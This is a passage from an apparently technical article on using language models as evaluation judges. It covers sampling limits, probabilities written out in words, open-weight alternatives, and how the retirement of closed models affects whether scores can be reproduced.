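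The average of five marks from GPT-4o correlated with human scores almost as well without written feedback (0.664) as with it (0.666), so an evaluator can sample repeatedly and cheaply by asking only for the mark. But this saving may not be available with newer models. OpenAI advises developers who had switched reasoning off, or set it to "minimal", to use "low" with GPT-6.2, so the evaluator may have to pay for reasoning in each of the five replies.

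Newer interfaces also give the evaluator less control over sampling. GPT-6.2 does not accept a temperature setting. The latest general-purpose Gemini models no longer support setting the temperature or the number of candidate replies, according to Firebase's guide *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*. Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 1 but returns only one reply per request, so an evaluator who wants 20 samples has to send the prompt 20 times.

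The average of sampled scores is harder to interpret when the temperature is unknown. Suppose a judge's probabilities for scores of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses these probabilities, but sampling at 0.5 changes them to about 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20. Averages of scores sampled at 0.5 can still rank responses, but they no longer estimate the expected score under the original probabilities.

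Sampling replies works worst when a judge is nearly certain. In Gulati and Wunder's test of Gemma on GSM8K, the probability of "yes" was at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 for 1,270 of 1,319 solutions. If a judge were sampled 20 times, a solution with a probability of 0.98 would get all "yes" replies two thirds of the time, and one with 0.999 almost always would. So 20 replies usually can't rank these two solutions, though the exact probabilities can.

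### Asking for a probability in words

A judge that returns only text can still give a probability in its answer. The evaluator might prompt it for the chance, from 0 to 100, that a summary is faithful to its source. The evaluator could also request the chance of each possible score, then calculate the expected score.

A probability that the judge writes in its answer is generated text and may not match its token probabilities. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since written probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities in Landesberg's test. Written probabilities also suit judges that reason before giving a verdict, because the judge can write "60%" even when the token probability of its final verdict would be almost 1.

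Written probabilities are likely to produce more ties than exact ones, because a model may use only a few of the possible values, as GPT-5 did when it scored answers for Landesberg. Averaging several replies can break some ties. An evaluator who uses the percentages to decide which responses a person should check also needs some human labels to find out whether "90%" means nine in ten.

### Using an open-weight judge instead

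The most complete solution is to replace the closed judge with an open-weight one. Evaluators who run the model themselves can read every quantity in the table of needs, including prompt-token probabilities and hidden states. Using a hosted copy is easier, but the host may return only the generated tokens and their most likely alternatives.

Switching to an open-weight judge may mean losing some general ability, since many of the strongest models are closed. But a current open-weight judge would still be far newer than the judges in most of the studies that compare the approaches. General ability is also only a rough guide to judging ability, as the poor results of newer models on research proposals suggest.

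A judge may not need to write as well as the models it scores. Ito and colleagues describe Prism-src, which scores a translation by the probability that a separate multilingual translation model gives it. They cite one study that raises the concern that such methods need a high-performing judge, and another suggesting that a translation model can correctly rank models that translate better than it does. They call for more research, so an evaluator should not assume that a weak judge can recognise the best of several strong responses.

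The choice is often between a stronger closed judge's written mark and a weaker open judge's probabilities or hidden states. Girrbach and colleagues found that using expected scores raised pairwise accuracy by four to six percentage points for three of their four judges. A gain of that size could make up for a small difference in ability but not a large one, such as the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B in the 2026 translation competition. The reliable way to choose is to test both judges on the same human-scored responses.

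Measurements from an open-weight model used in place of a closed one apply only to the open-weight model. If GPT-6.2 gives a summary a 3, the open-weight model's probabilities do not show how close GPT-6.2 was to giving it a 4.

### Scores that nobody can repeat

A provider can change or withdraw a closed judge, after which nobody can reproduce its old scores. Anyone can still download UniXcoder and recompute the BERTScores in Wang and colleagues' study, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date of davinci-002, the study's judge for GPTScore and FFLM. The version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues prompted will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to the list OpenAI published in November 2026. The last versions of GPT-4, the judge in the best-known tests of G-Eval and MT-Bench, had shutdown dates in March and October 2026.

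Providers can retire closed models at short notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. But OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three months before their shutdown.

Developers can see when a model has been shut down, but they may not notice when their requests are redirected to another model. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A scoring program that still used the old name would have kept running with a different judge. If the new judge gave scores 0.3 points higher on average, a developer might have mistaken the difference for an improvement in the responses.

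Providers also retire embedding models. Google's text-embedding-004 reached its shutdown date on 14 January 2026, according to the AI Tools History Archive. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so an evaluator who loses a model has to recompute the vectors of every stored reference before comparing new responses with them.

A closed judge may give the same response different scores even when the model has not changed. In the past, evaluators reduced this variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Wang and colleagues did for some of their judges, but GPT-6.2 does not allow that setting. Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface ignores the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. Evaluators can still report how many replies each score is based on and how much those replies varied.

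To keep results comparable after a change of judge, the evaluator can save a fixed set of responses and score it with both judges while the old one is still available. OpenAI similarly advises developers to run representative requests on both models before switching. If the saved responses also have human scores, the evaluator can check whether the new judge agrees with people better or only gives higher marks. A stored copy of an open-weight judge avoids forced changes, but its scores can still shift if the evaluator changes the prompt, the numerical precision or the software that runs it, so these details should also be reported with the results.
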